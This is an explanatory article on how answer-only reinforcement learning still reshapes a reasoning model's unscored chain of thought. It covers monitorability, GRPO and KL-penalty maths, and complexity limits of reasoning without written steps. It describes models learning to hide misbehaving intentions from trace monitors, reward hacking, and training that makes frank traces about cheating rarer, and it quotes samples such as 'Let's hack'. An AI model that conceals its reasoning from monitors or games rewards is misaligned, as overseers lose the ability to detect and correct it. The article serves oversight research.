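# How training on answers changes a model's unscored reasoning

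## Reasoning text, final answers and what a reward reads

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers a question or takes an action. This working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and what the user or task receives afterwards is its final answer. Developers train these models largely by scoring what they write and adjusting them towards output that scores well. Some developers score only the final answer and don't let graders see the trace, because they want the trace to be an undistorted record of how the model reached its answer. Training may still alter the trace, because the trace helps produce the answers that score well and the same network writes both.

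A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that anyone can download, has 201,088 of them, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, about 117 billion in the larger gpt-oss model and 21 billion in the smaller. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, set out:

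P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Because of the random draw, the same question can yield a different trace and a different answer on every run.

The model itself writes the switch from reasoning to answering, since nothing in this loop separates the two. In gpt-oss, special tokens mark each message's "channel": "analysis" for the trace, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for text meant for the user. A typical output opens the analysis channel, gives the reasoning, closes that message, then opens the final channel and gives the answer. In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) points out that the text between the markers is ordinary text, which a parser outside the model routes into a separate stream. The model learns this division, and reasoning can still appear outside its channel. Ronacher describes older models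 that, with thinking disabled, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool instead.

By the time the answer begins, the trace is simply part of the text that the network has in front of it, just as the question is. So the product above splits in two:

P(trace and answer | question) = P(trace | question) × P(answer | question and trace)

The same weights compute both factors.

### Three ways of training

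Before any of the methods below, a model learns in pretraining to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the training objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the developer masks the prompt, so the model is trained to predict only the response. The example responses may contain traces. This method uses no reward, so the training depends on which tokens the developer includes in the target text and leaves unmasked.

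In preference training, people or another model compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score r, so that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

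Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the reward model with a test. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20. The model adds them up and puts 77 in a box. A few lines of code then extract the boxed number and compare it with the right answer, and the reward is 1. The score doesn't depend on how the model got to 77. When the task is to write a program, the check is a set of unit tests.

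The algorithm that turns such rewards into updates is often group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 in DeepSeek's case. Each response then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) calculates advantages for groups of five responses. If one response is right, it gets +1.79 and each wrong one gets −0.45. If four are right, each gets +0.45 and the wrong one gets −1.79. If all five get the same score, the group provides no training signal. The most important detail for the trace is that GRPO assigns the same advantage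 to every token in a response, as Lambert notes, and most of those tokens can be reasoning. According to OpenAI, the smaller gpt-oss model writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of trace per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition in which each answer is a single number.

### Reading, updating and showing

Someone who says that a model's trace "was not trained" could mean that no reward was computed from it, that no update affected it, or that it was never meant for an audience. In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false.

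A reward reads the trace if the trace is one of the inputs used to compute the score. A reward's name doesn't reliably show whether it does. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines an "outcome reward model" as one that scores the complete response, including the reasoning steps, so a developer can use an outcome reward and still be grading the trace. Other rewards depend only on the response's form. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists format rewards, which check that the response has the expected structure, and rewards for hitting a desired length. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) puts direct pressure on the trace by having a language model grade the text inside the reasoning tags for coherence, relevance and whether its steps support the answer.

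On-policy distillation also scores any reasoning trace in a response, though hardly anyone would call it grading. A student model writes the response, and a teacher model rates every token, including those in the trace, by the probability the teacher assigns to it. Lambert names Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 among recent models that use several such teachers in a final stage of training.

An update touches the trace if the training step raises or lowers the probability of particular trace tokens. Reinforcement learning normally does this even when the trace is not scored, because "one final reward supervises many tokens", as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. By contrast, *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss and Qwen-3 models to predict people's choices among fixed options. The training forced a direct answer, with an empty trace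 in Qwen-3's case, and computed the loss only at the answer token, so there were no trace tokens to update. The training still changed the weights, which the model will also use to generate any later trace.

Whether users see the trace is a product decision. OpenAI hid the raw traces of o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a summary written by a model (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). A developer can score a hidden trace or leave a visible one unscored. But visibility can still affect training indirectly. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that seeing the trace may sway human raters' preferences, and a reward model fitted to those preferences carries the effect into training even when the reward isn't computed from the trace.

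DeepSeek-R1 was trained with several rewards, which differed in whether they scored the reasoning trace. The accuracy reward scored the answer, while the language-consistency reward measured the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, which *DeepSeek-R1* explains as a way to limit interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward was based on the whole response, including the trace.

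| Training setup | Does a reward read the trace? | Does the update touch trace tokens? | Does the user see the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero: accuracy and format rewards | Only its tags | Yes | Yes, open weights |
| DeepSeek-R1: helpfulness reward | No | Yes | Yes, open weights |
| DeepSeek-R1: harmlessness and language rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes, open weights |
| OpenAI o1: reinforcement learning | Not for policy compliance or user preferences | Yes | Only a summary |
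| Fine-tuning on examples that include traces | No reward, but the trace is part of the target | Yes | Depends on the product |
| Fine-tuning on answers with an empty trace | No reward and no trace | No | Nothing to see in training; later traces depend on the product |

### Why leave the trace unscored

The safety argument is that a trace nobody grades may contain things that a graded answer would not. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to a network's internal activations, because training shapes it only indirectly, through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer. It can therefore show an intention to misbehave that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Their examples from misbehaving models include "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor, a program that reads traces and flags suspicious ones, can catch lines like these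 before the model acts.

OpenAI made the same case when it released o1. It wrote that for monitoring to work, the model must be free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form", so the company could not train the reasoning text to comply with policy or suit user preferences. By the time of gpt-oss, OpenAI could cite its own experimental finding that models under direct pressure against "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and continue misbehaving.

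DeepSeek had another motive for leaving reasoning unscored. It suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover, and it had seen learned reward models lead to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore describes a first model, R1-Zero, trained with no constraint on the content of its reasoning. So an unscored trace doesn't prove that the developer intended to monitor it. Leaving traces unscored also has drawbacks. R1-Zero's traces mixed English and Chinese, and OpenAI warns that raw gpt-oss traces can contain made-up content and language outside its safety policies. Developers are somewhat tempted to clean up such text, and their policies on doing so differ.

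### What makes a trace informative

Monitorability is how well a reader can infer properties of the model's behaviour from the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a testable definition in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A behaviour is monitorable for a given class of monitors if a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a baseline on held-out cases. They distinguish this from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the computation inside the network.

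The baseline matters a lot in that definition. In one of their tests, a jury of three OpenAI models judged 59 security analyses, with access to the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. The jury's exact accuracy was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by always guessing the most common label. In another test, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint from an authority had changed, but a rule using only the final answer did just as well, so the result doesn't show that reading the trace helped.

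Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, turn the idea into a quantity. Call the prompt X, the trace Z, the answer O, and the property of interest Y, for instance whether a program cheats on its tests. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads prompt and trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt alone. They prove that

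0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information, or how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. For δ to be above zero, trace and answer must be statistically connected. That connection is not enough, because the trace may be informative about the wrong part of the answer. A trace could settle every variable name in a program and give no clue as to whether the program cheats.

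This δ is an upper limit that real monitors will often fall short of, and its baseline is lenient, since many real monitors can read the answer too. It is useful here because it depends on the model that writes the trace, so training can change it, as Anwar and colleagues stress.

### The inference

The case for trusting an unscored trace usually rests on a short chain of reasoning:

1. No reward reads the trace.
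2. So nothing in training selects among traces.
3. So the trace stays as informative about the model's behaviour as it was.

Developers can be wrong about whether their own training pipelines leave reasoning unscored. OpenAI found that graders had access to reasoning traces in some of the reinforcement learning used to train its recent models, and Anthropic has also graded traces by accident, as the safety group Redwood Research notes in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

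Even if the premise holds, it only weakly supports the conclusion that "nothing selects". Korbak and colleagues say that pure outcome training puts the reasoning under no optimisation pressure "other than helping lead to a correct answer", but that exception is large. A trace that happens to precede a right answer gets the same positive advantage as the answer, so training selects traces through their answers. Shared weights also allow spillover, because an update aimed at answer tokens changes the network that produces the traces. Korbak and colleagues raise this possibility for answers trained to score well with a preference model.

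The last step also has a gap, even if we accept the other two. Informativeness depends on both the trace and what the model does after writing it. Training could leave P(trace | question) unchanged and change only P(answer | question and trace), so that the model writes the same reasoning but acts on it less. δ would then fall without any visible change in the traces.

Rewarding correct answers favours traces that help the model reach them. When the model cannot do the task without written reasoning, this pressure may keep the trace tied to the answer. Evidence that answer-only training changes traces therefore does not establish whether they become less useful for monitoring.

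## How a reward on the answer changes the reasoning before it

A reinforcement learning update moves a model's weights along the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which a small change raises the average reward fastest. When a response consists of a reasoning trace and an answer, writing out this gradient shows how a reward that depends only on the answer still affects the trace.

### The trace's part of the gradient

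Let x be the question, c the trace and y the answer, and let π stand for the model's probabilities. The reward R(y) depends on the answer alone. Training tries to raise the average reward over everything the model might write:

J = Σ π(c, y | x) · R(y)

The sum runs over all possible traces and answers, and the weights affect J only through the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

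∇J = E[R(y) · ∇log π(c, y | x)]

where E is the average over responses that the model samples. The logarithm turns the product of the trace's probability and the answer's into a sum:

∇J = E[R(y) · ∇log π(c | x)] + E[R(y) · ∇log π(y | x, c)]

The first term adjusts the trace and the second adjusts the answer, but both change the same weights, so the second term can also change the trace.

In the first term, the answer matters only through its reward. So we can replace R(y) with its average over the answers the model might give after writing c. Call this average V(c). If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(c) is simply the model's chance of answering correctly once it has written c. The trace term becomes

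E[V(c) · ∇log π(c | x)]

If a grader read each trace c and scored it V(c), the model's own success rate after writing that trace, the expected trace term would be exactly the same. An answer-only reward is therefore, on average, also a reward on the trace.

Subtracting the mean success rate V̄ from V(c) doesn't change the average gradient, because the model's probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the subtracted term average to zero. The trace term is then E[(V(c) − V̄) · ∇log π(c | x)], which raises the probability of traces with an above-average success rate and lowers the probability of the rest. GRPO's advantage is a noisy estimate of V(c) − V̄, based on a single answer per trace.

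The same holds for individual tokens. Averaged over all possible continuations, the push on a trace token is proportional to how much that token raises or lowers the model's chance of success, so a token that doesn't change that chance gets no push on average. But because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, it takes many samples to separate the tokens that affected success from those that didn't.

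V(c) measures how well this particular model answers after a trace, not how good the reasoning in the trace is. A muddled argument and a careful one get equal credit if the model is equally likely to answer correctly after each. If good answers tend to follow a certain phrase, training makes that phrase more likely, whether or not it helped produce them.

### Frank and bland traces

Suppose that at the start of training, half of a model's traces for some task are frank, meaning they mention its doubts and any shortcut it plans to take, and the other half are bland, meaning they leave these out. The model answers correctly after 50% of the frank traces and 80% of the bland ones. The gap might arise because writing down a shortcut sometimes leads the model to abandon it, or because the bland style tends to come with more careful arithmetic, but the calculation is the same either way.

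For example, a GRPO group of 20 responses could match these rates exactly, with 10 frank traces followed by 5 right answers and 10 bland traces followed by 8. The mean reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right response gets an advantage of +0.73 and each wrong one gets −1.36. The 5 frank traces that led to right answers therefore become more likely, but the average advantage is −0.31 for frank traces and +0.31 for bland ones.

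How far this goes depends partly on what holds the model near its starting point. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and the original. The divergence is zero when the two give every response the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. For this objective the best possible policy has an exact formula:

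π\*(c, y | x) ∝ π₀(c, y | x) · e^(R(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the original model. Each right response has its probability multiplied by e^(1/β), each wrong one keeps its old weight, and everything is then rescaled to sum to 1. Adding up over the answers, a trace with success rate q has its weight multiplied by

1 − q + q · e^(1/β)

With β = 0.5, e^(1/β) is about 7.39. The multiplier is 4.19 for frank traces and 6.11 for bland ones, so the even split becomes about 41% frank and 59% bland.

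Training improves the answers much more than it shifts the mix of traces. The success rate rises from 50% to 88% after a frank trace, from 80% to 97% after a bland one, and from 65% to 93% overall. If the mix had shifted to 41% frank and 59% bland but the success rate after each kind had not changed, overall success would have risen to only 68%.

This also explains why relaxing the penalty has only a mild effect on the traces. As β goes to 0, the formula approaches the original model restricted to its right answers. Of every 100 responses from the original model, 40 were bland and right and 25 were frank and right, so the bland share tends to 40/65, or about 62%. Because the answers adapt, the model becomes nearly as reliable after frank traces as after bland ones, and switching to bland traces would gain little more reward. If the answers could not adapt, training would instead multiply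 each trace's weight by e^(q/β), and the bland share would approach 100% as β goes to 0.

| β | Bland share when answers adapt | Bland share when answers stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 95% |
| towards 0 | 62% | 100% |

The reassuring result in the first column depends on the original model succeeding often enough after a frank trace. Suppose it succeeded only 1% of the time, perhaps because passing the task requires cheating and the model rarely cheats once it has written the plan down. The frank share would then tend to 0.01/0.81, a little over 1%. Training only mildly favors bland reasoning when success rates after frank and bland traces differ slightly, but a large difference can nearly eliminate frank traces, even when the answers are free to adapt.

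### Without an anchor

Without a KL penalty, the problem has no single best policy. A model that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward whatever mixture of traces it writes, so its final mixture depends on the path that training took. While bland traces still lead to more right answers than frank ones, updates increase the share of bland traces. This stops once the model answers equally well after both. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly one term of the gradient shifts the mixture and how quickly the other improves the answers after frank traces. The model also gets more practice at answering after whichever kind of trace it writes more often, so a kind that is more common early in training can become more common still.

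Under the KL penalty, two kinds of trace with the same success rate get the same multiplier, so at the optimum their shares are unchanged. Without the penalty, their shares can drift. In a group of 16 responses, a word that has no effect on the answer will often appear in more of the right answers than the wrong ones by luck, and the update then makes it more likely. Chance could equally have made the word less likely, but in either case nothing brings it back to its old frequency. A changed habit in a model's traces is therefore not enough to show that training selected for it. Repeating the run helps somewhat, because drift should go different ways in different runs, while a steady advantage should push the same way each time.

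Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) simulated the unanchored case in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Their toy model chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward, and some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward. They trained the model for 2,000 GRPO updates with no KL penalty, using the same reward function in every run. The trait became more common when high-quality actions tended to have it, and rarer when low-quality actions did. Each action's chance of reward never changed, which corresponds to the second column of the table.

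To keep track of such changes, Soubki and colleagues use an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s be how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If T is the average of s, then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The second term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, since a given text has the trait to the same degree whichever version of the model wrote it. In the frank and bland example, s is 1 for bland traces and 0 for frank ones, and ω is 1.19 for bland traces and 0.81 for frank ones. The covariance of ω and s is 0.093, which is the rise in the share of bland traces from 50% to just over 59%.

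Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an instruction to work step by step and a hint that another person had suggested a certain option. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training condition, and a control condition had no hints. After training, they measured how often changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer to match.

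When hints were absent or were right 10% or 25% of the time, the effect was near zero. When hints were right half the time, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. At 75% and at 90%, two of three runs did. The example prompt has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, while one that is right half the time gives a quick improvement to a model that can't yet do the sums. Learning the arithmetic brings a still higher reward, and the model was capable of it, since the control runs reached 99% on unhinted questions. Runs with the same reward and hint accuracy ended with different behavior, as one would expect if the outcome depends on the path training takes, but three runs per condition are too few to show how often each outcome occurs.

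Following a hint is a property of the answer, and in these runs it was one cause of reward. A second experiment comes closer to testing traits that merely accompany success. Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths problems and tracked 15 internal features, chosen by how strongly each correlated with reward at the start. Positively correlated features generally rose and negatively correlated ones generally fell, mostly within the first five of 20 updates. The five with almost no correlation stayed close to their initial levels overall, although some moved temporarily. This run used a small KL penalty, so it doesn't test how far such features would drift without one.

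In all these experiments, the Price equation closely matched the measured changes. But the equation is an identity, and it would hold for any update, even a random one, because ω is computed from the model's probabilities after the update. The close match shows that the researchers can estimate the terms from samples, which is useful, though it doesn't show why ω took the values it did. They acknowledge this limit and describe the equation as an accounting mechanism rather than a forecast.

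### From accounting to causes

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) attempts the forecast, at least for the start of training. It takes the model before any reinforcement learning and asks how a feature such as response length will respond to the first small step. The answer resembles an equation that the biologist Russell Lande derived for how a population responds to selection. For plain gradient ascent it comes to

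rate of change of the feature = Σ μₖ · zₖ · rₖ

Each k labels a direction in which the weights can move. The number μₖ measures how strongly moving in that direction changes the model's output probabilities, and zₖ and rₖ measure how closely the feature and the reward, respectively, line up with that direction.

The weights μₖ qualify the rule that training increases whatever correlates with reward. The rule is exact if the model can adjust the probability of every trace separately, as in the toy calculation. A neural network can't, because each change to its parameters alters the probabilities of many texts at once. Two features equally correlated with reward could change at different speeds because the network can shift one more easily than the other. A feature could even move in the opposite direction from the one its correlation predicts. *Steepest Paths First* uses this weighting to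 explain why standard training tends to lengthen responses, and why that tendency reversed after a change in the prompts and the token budget.

Predicting the first training step doesn't show which of several pressures changes a trait over a whole run. Apollo Research, a safety lab, addresses this question in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on a range of training pipelines and models. Apollo Research points out that most discussion of how traits spread is still qualitative, and argues that measurements would give people who disagree something to compare. In practice, it aims to find the pressure behind a misaligned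 trait and intervene there.

With unscored traces, the choice of remedy would depend heavily on such a measurement. Suppose frank reasoning becomes rarer during a training run. If this happens because bland traces lead to more right answers, the developer could find the tasks where frankness lowers reward and change them. If the cause is drift, a stronger anchor to the original model may be enough. If updates to the answer tokens are changing the traces through shared weights, neither remedy addresses the cause. The developer can't tell these cases apart just by counting frank traces before and after training.

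### A task where the trace's form can be proved

So far, the kinds of trace have been fixed in advance, and training has only changed how often each appeared. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) use a task simple enough for proofs to study how an answer-only reward can turn initially messy reasoning into an orderly procedure.

The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, then gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain containing that starting point. With chains of four points, a prompt might contain the links 5→1, 7→2, 8→4, 3→5, 2→8 and 1→6, and the starting point 7. The right answer is 4, reached through 2 and 8. The model can write any number of other points first. Its output ends as soon as it writes the end of either chain, here 4 or 6, and the reward is 1 if that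 end is the right one. Nothing else in the output affects the reward. For long enough chains, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't reliably answer in one step, so it needs to write intermediate points first.

At first the model sometimes steps forward along a link, sometimes steps backward, and sometimes jumps to the other chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, with suitable training questions, rewarding only the answer turns this into a step-by-step walk along the chain. For any small ε, training reaches a point where every step goes forward with probability at least 1 − ε. The time this takes grows with the square of the chain length. The trained model also walks forward from starting points that never appeared in training.

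Because the two chains are symmetric, a model that has made a long jump is equally likely to finish at either end, so its expected reward from there is one half. Only outputs that avoid jumps have a higher expected reward. Training therefore makes jumps and backward steps rarer, even though only the final answer is rewarded.

For the training questions to be "suitable", some of them must be easy. Suppose that at each step a model goes forward with probability one half and otherwise jumps. If it starts three steps from the end, it gets there without jumping one time in eight, and its overall success rate is about 56%. Going forward slightly more often would noticeably raise that rate. If it starts 50 steps away, it avoids jumping only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so its success rate is almost exactly 50%, and going forward slightly more often makes no detectable difference. A second theorem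 shows that if every training question starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the distribution of the model's outputs stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length. In this case the unscored trace stays almost the same, but only because the model isn't learning the task.

The proofs cover a very small model, with a single layer of simplified attention and only one of its two weight matrices trained. They also assume idealised gradient ascent and a starting model that already steps forward somewhat more often than backward. The theorem on easy questions requires every training question to start either close to the end or far from it, a restriction that Ran-Milo and colleagues suspect is only a by-product of their method. They relaxed most of these assumptions in further experiments and saw the same behaviour.

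They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. The reward depended on the final answer and the output format. On test problems of difficulty 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy after training only on that difficulty, and 96.2% after training on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15. A mix that stopped at difficulty 10 still gave 91.6%, but easy problems alone weren't enough.

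Ran-Milo and colleagues had a language model classify 100 correct solutions that the trained Qwen wrote for a version of the task where the relevant variables form a single chain. The classifier found that in 98 of them, Qwen traced the chain back from the target variable and then calculated forward. Since the sample includes only correct solutions from after training, it doesn't show how much of this approach came from the reward rather than from Qwen's existing habits. It does show that a model can write reasoning a reader can follow even when the steps earned no reward of their own.

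The reward doesn't require such tidy traces, though. In the chain task, Ran-Milo and colleagues also construct a model that usually steps backward, occasionally steps forward and almost never changes chains. Its walk up and down the correct chain can be made arbitrarily long, yet its expected reward can be as close to 1 as that of the direct walker. Training finds the orderly trace because of where the model starts and how the gradient moves it from there, which is why the assumption about the starting model matters. If a model already wandered but nearly always reached the right end, V(c) would be close to 1 for almost every trace it wrote, and an answer-only reward would give it little push to reason more directly.

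## Problems that a model cannot solve without written reasoning

Rewarding right answers may protect a model's written reasoning on tasks that the model can't do without writing, such as the chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues. How far this argument extends depends on which tasks require writing and which parts of the writing the model needs to reach the answer.

### Fixed depth, and how writing adds to it

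A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. For each token in the text, every layer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, using the hidden states that the layer below computed for that token and the tokens before it. One run of the network, called a forward pass, therefore allows only as many steps in a row as there are layers. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

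A model can get around this limit by writing tokens. The last layer's output becomes a token, which the next pass feeds into the first layer and processes through every layer again. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs 1,000 passes in sequence, and each pass can build on what the earlier ones wrote.

Complexity theorists describe such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and each gate can take any number of inputs. Majority gates let a circuit count, and TC⁰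 includes multiplication, division and sorting.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that a single forward pass can't solve anything outside TC⁰. The proof applies to networks with about log n bits of precision per number when the input has n tokens, which is just enough to represent positions and sums over them. The benefit of written steps depends on how their number grows with n. With about log n steps, the model stays within L, the problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps would help. With about n steps, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. If the number of steps can be any power of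 n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The steps add power only if these larger classes contain problems outside TC⁰, which complexity theorists believe but haven't proved. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified way of normalising hidden states. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

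*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for networks that store each number with a fixed number of bits. In one pass, such a network can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits without majority gates. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can. In the paper's experiments, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as composing permutations and repeated squaring, especially in networks with few layers.

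### A product worked by hand

The standard example of a problem that seems to need many steps in a row is multiplying elements of the group A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. These rearrangements are called even permutations. In the group's "word problem", the input is a sequence of n even permutations, and the answer is their product, the single permutation that results from applying them in order. A random guess is right one time in 60, or about 1.7% of the time.

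This small example uses two permutations from *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026). The first, a, swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and leaves 5 alone. The second, b, sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 1, and leaves 2 and 4 alone. For the word a, b, b, a, each row below shows where each number has ended up so far.

| Applied so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
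| a | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| a, b | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| a, b, b | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| a, b, b, a | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Each row depends only on the row above and the next letter, so a model that writes one row per letter can handle a word of any length by repeating the same small step. Counting letters doesn't give the product, because the word a, a, b, b has the same letters as a, b, b, a but a different product, 5 2 1 4 3.

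A faster method is to multiply neighbouring letters in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. Eight letters then take three rounds instead of seven steps. But the number of rounds still grows with the logarithm of the word's length, so a network with a fixed number of layers will eventually have too few layers for longer words. The class NC¹ consists of the problems that logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates can solve. The word problem of A₅ is one of the hardest in that class, so a constant-depth circuit that solved it would make TC⁰ and NC¹ equal.

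### The ceiling of a task

The earlier theorems are about which problems some transformer could solve with a long enough trace. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, start from a transformer that somebody has already trained, by whatever method, and ask how well it can do without the content of its trace. They call a circuit "shallow" if its depth is constant and its size is polynomial, as in TC⁰, and define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach:

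ceiling = highest value of P(C(x) = y(x)) over circuits C of depth at most d and size at most nˢ

Here x is a random input and y(x) is its correct answer. The limits d and s stay fixed while n grows. Without them, a large enough circuit could store the answer to every input of a given length, and the ceiling would always be 1. Running a trained transformer once, or any fixed number of times, amounts to running a shallow circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

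He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality. A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit gets every input right. This is a weak condition, because the failures may be very rare. For example, if nearly all the A₅ words in a test have at most three non-identity letters, a shallow circuit can pick out those letters and look up their product. Its accuracy is then close to 1, even though it fails on other words. A task is average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least a fixed share of the inputs. It is maximally serial if no shallow circuit beats guessing by more than a margin that shrinks to zero as inputs get longer.

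The word problem of S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, is average-case serial but not maximally serial. A shallow circuit can tell whether a word's product is odd or even by counting the odd permutations in the word. This leaves 60 candidates, so the circuit's accuracy is at most 1/60, twice the guessing rate. A₅ contains only the even permutations, so it offers no such shortcut. On uniformly random words from A₅, a shallow circuit can do no better than guess.

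The proof that random A₅ words are this hard converts any word g₁, …, gₙ into a random one by drawing random permutations h₀, …, hₙ from A₅ and replacing each letter gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. Neighbouring h's cancel, so the new word's product is h₀⁻¹ · y · hₙ, where y is the product of the original word. The new word is uniformly random, but anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover y from its product. A shallow circuit that did noticeably better than guessing on random words could therefore process many randomized copies of any word at once, and another shallow circuit could combine the results to solve the word problem exactly.

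That would be a contradiction only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is still unproved. Current techniques for proving what circuits can't do reach roughly as far as ACC⁰, a class with gates for counting remainders in place of majority gates, according to *Topology inside NC¹* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. But the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Unproved beliefs about complexity can also turn out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis, introduced in 1999, was the basis for many hardness results until OpenAI disproved it in October 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

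He and colleagues also give a version that needs no unproved assumption. It applies to networks that store each number with a fixed number of bits, so that "shallow" means AC⁰. The task is to tell whether a random string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. AC⁰ circuits provably do barely better than a coin toss at this.

### Necessity, depth and locality

According to Necessity, the first of three theorems in *Ceiling of a Task*, a model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling if its finished trace is replaced with something a shallow process can produce without using the trace. Such replacements include filler tokens, random tokens and the question repeated. The original trace may have taken thousands of forward passes to write, but it no longer affects the answer, which now depends only on two shallow stages, producing the replacement and running one forward pass. On the word problem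 of A₅, a model without the content of its trace can therefore only guess.

The Depth theorem covers attempts to imitate the trace. Suppose a shallow process reads the question and writes text meant to resemble the model's traces. Let η be the average total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. Then

accuracy − ceiling ≤ η

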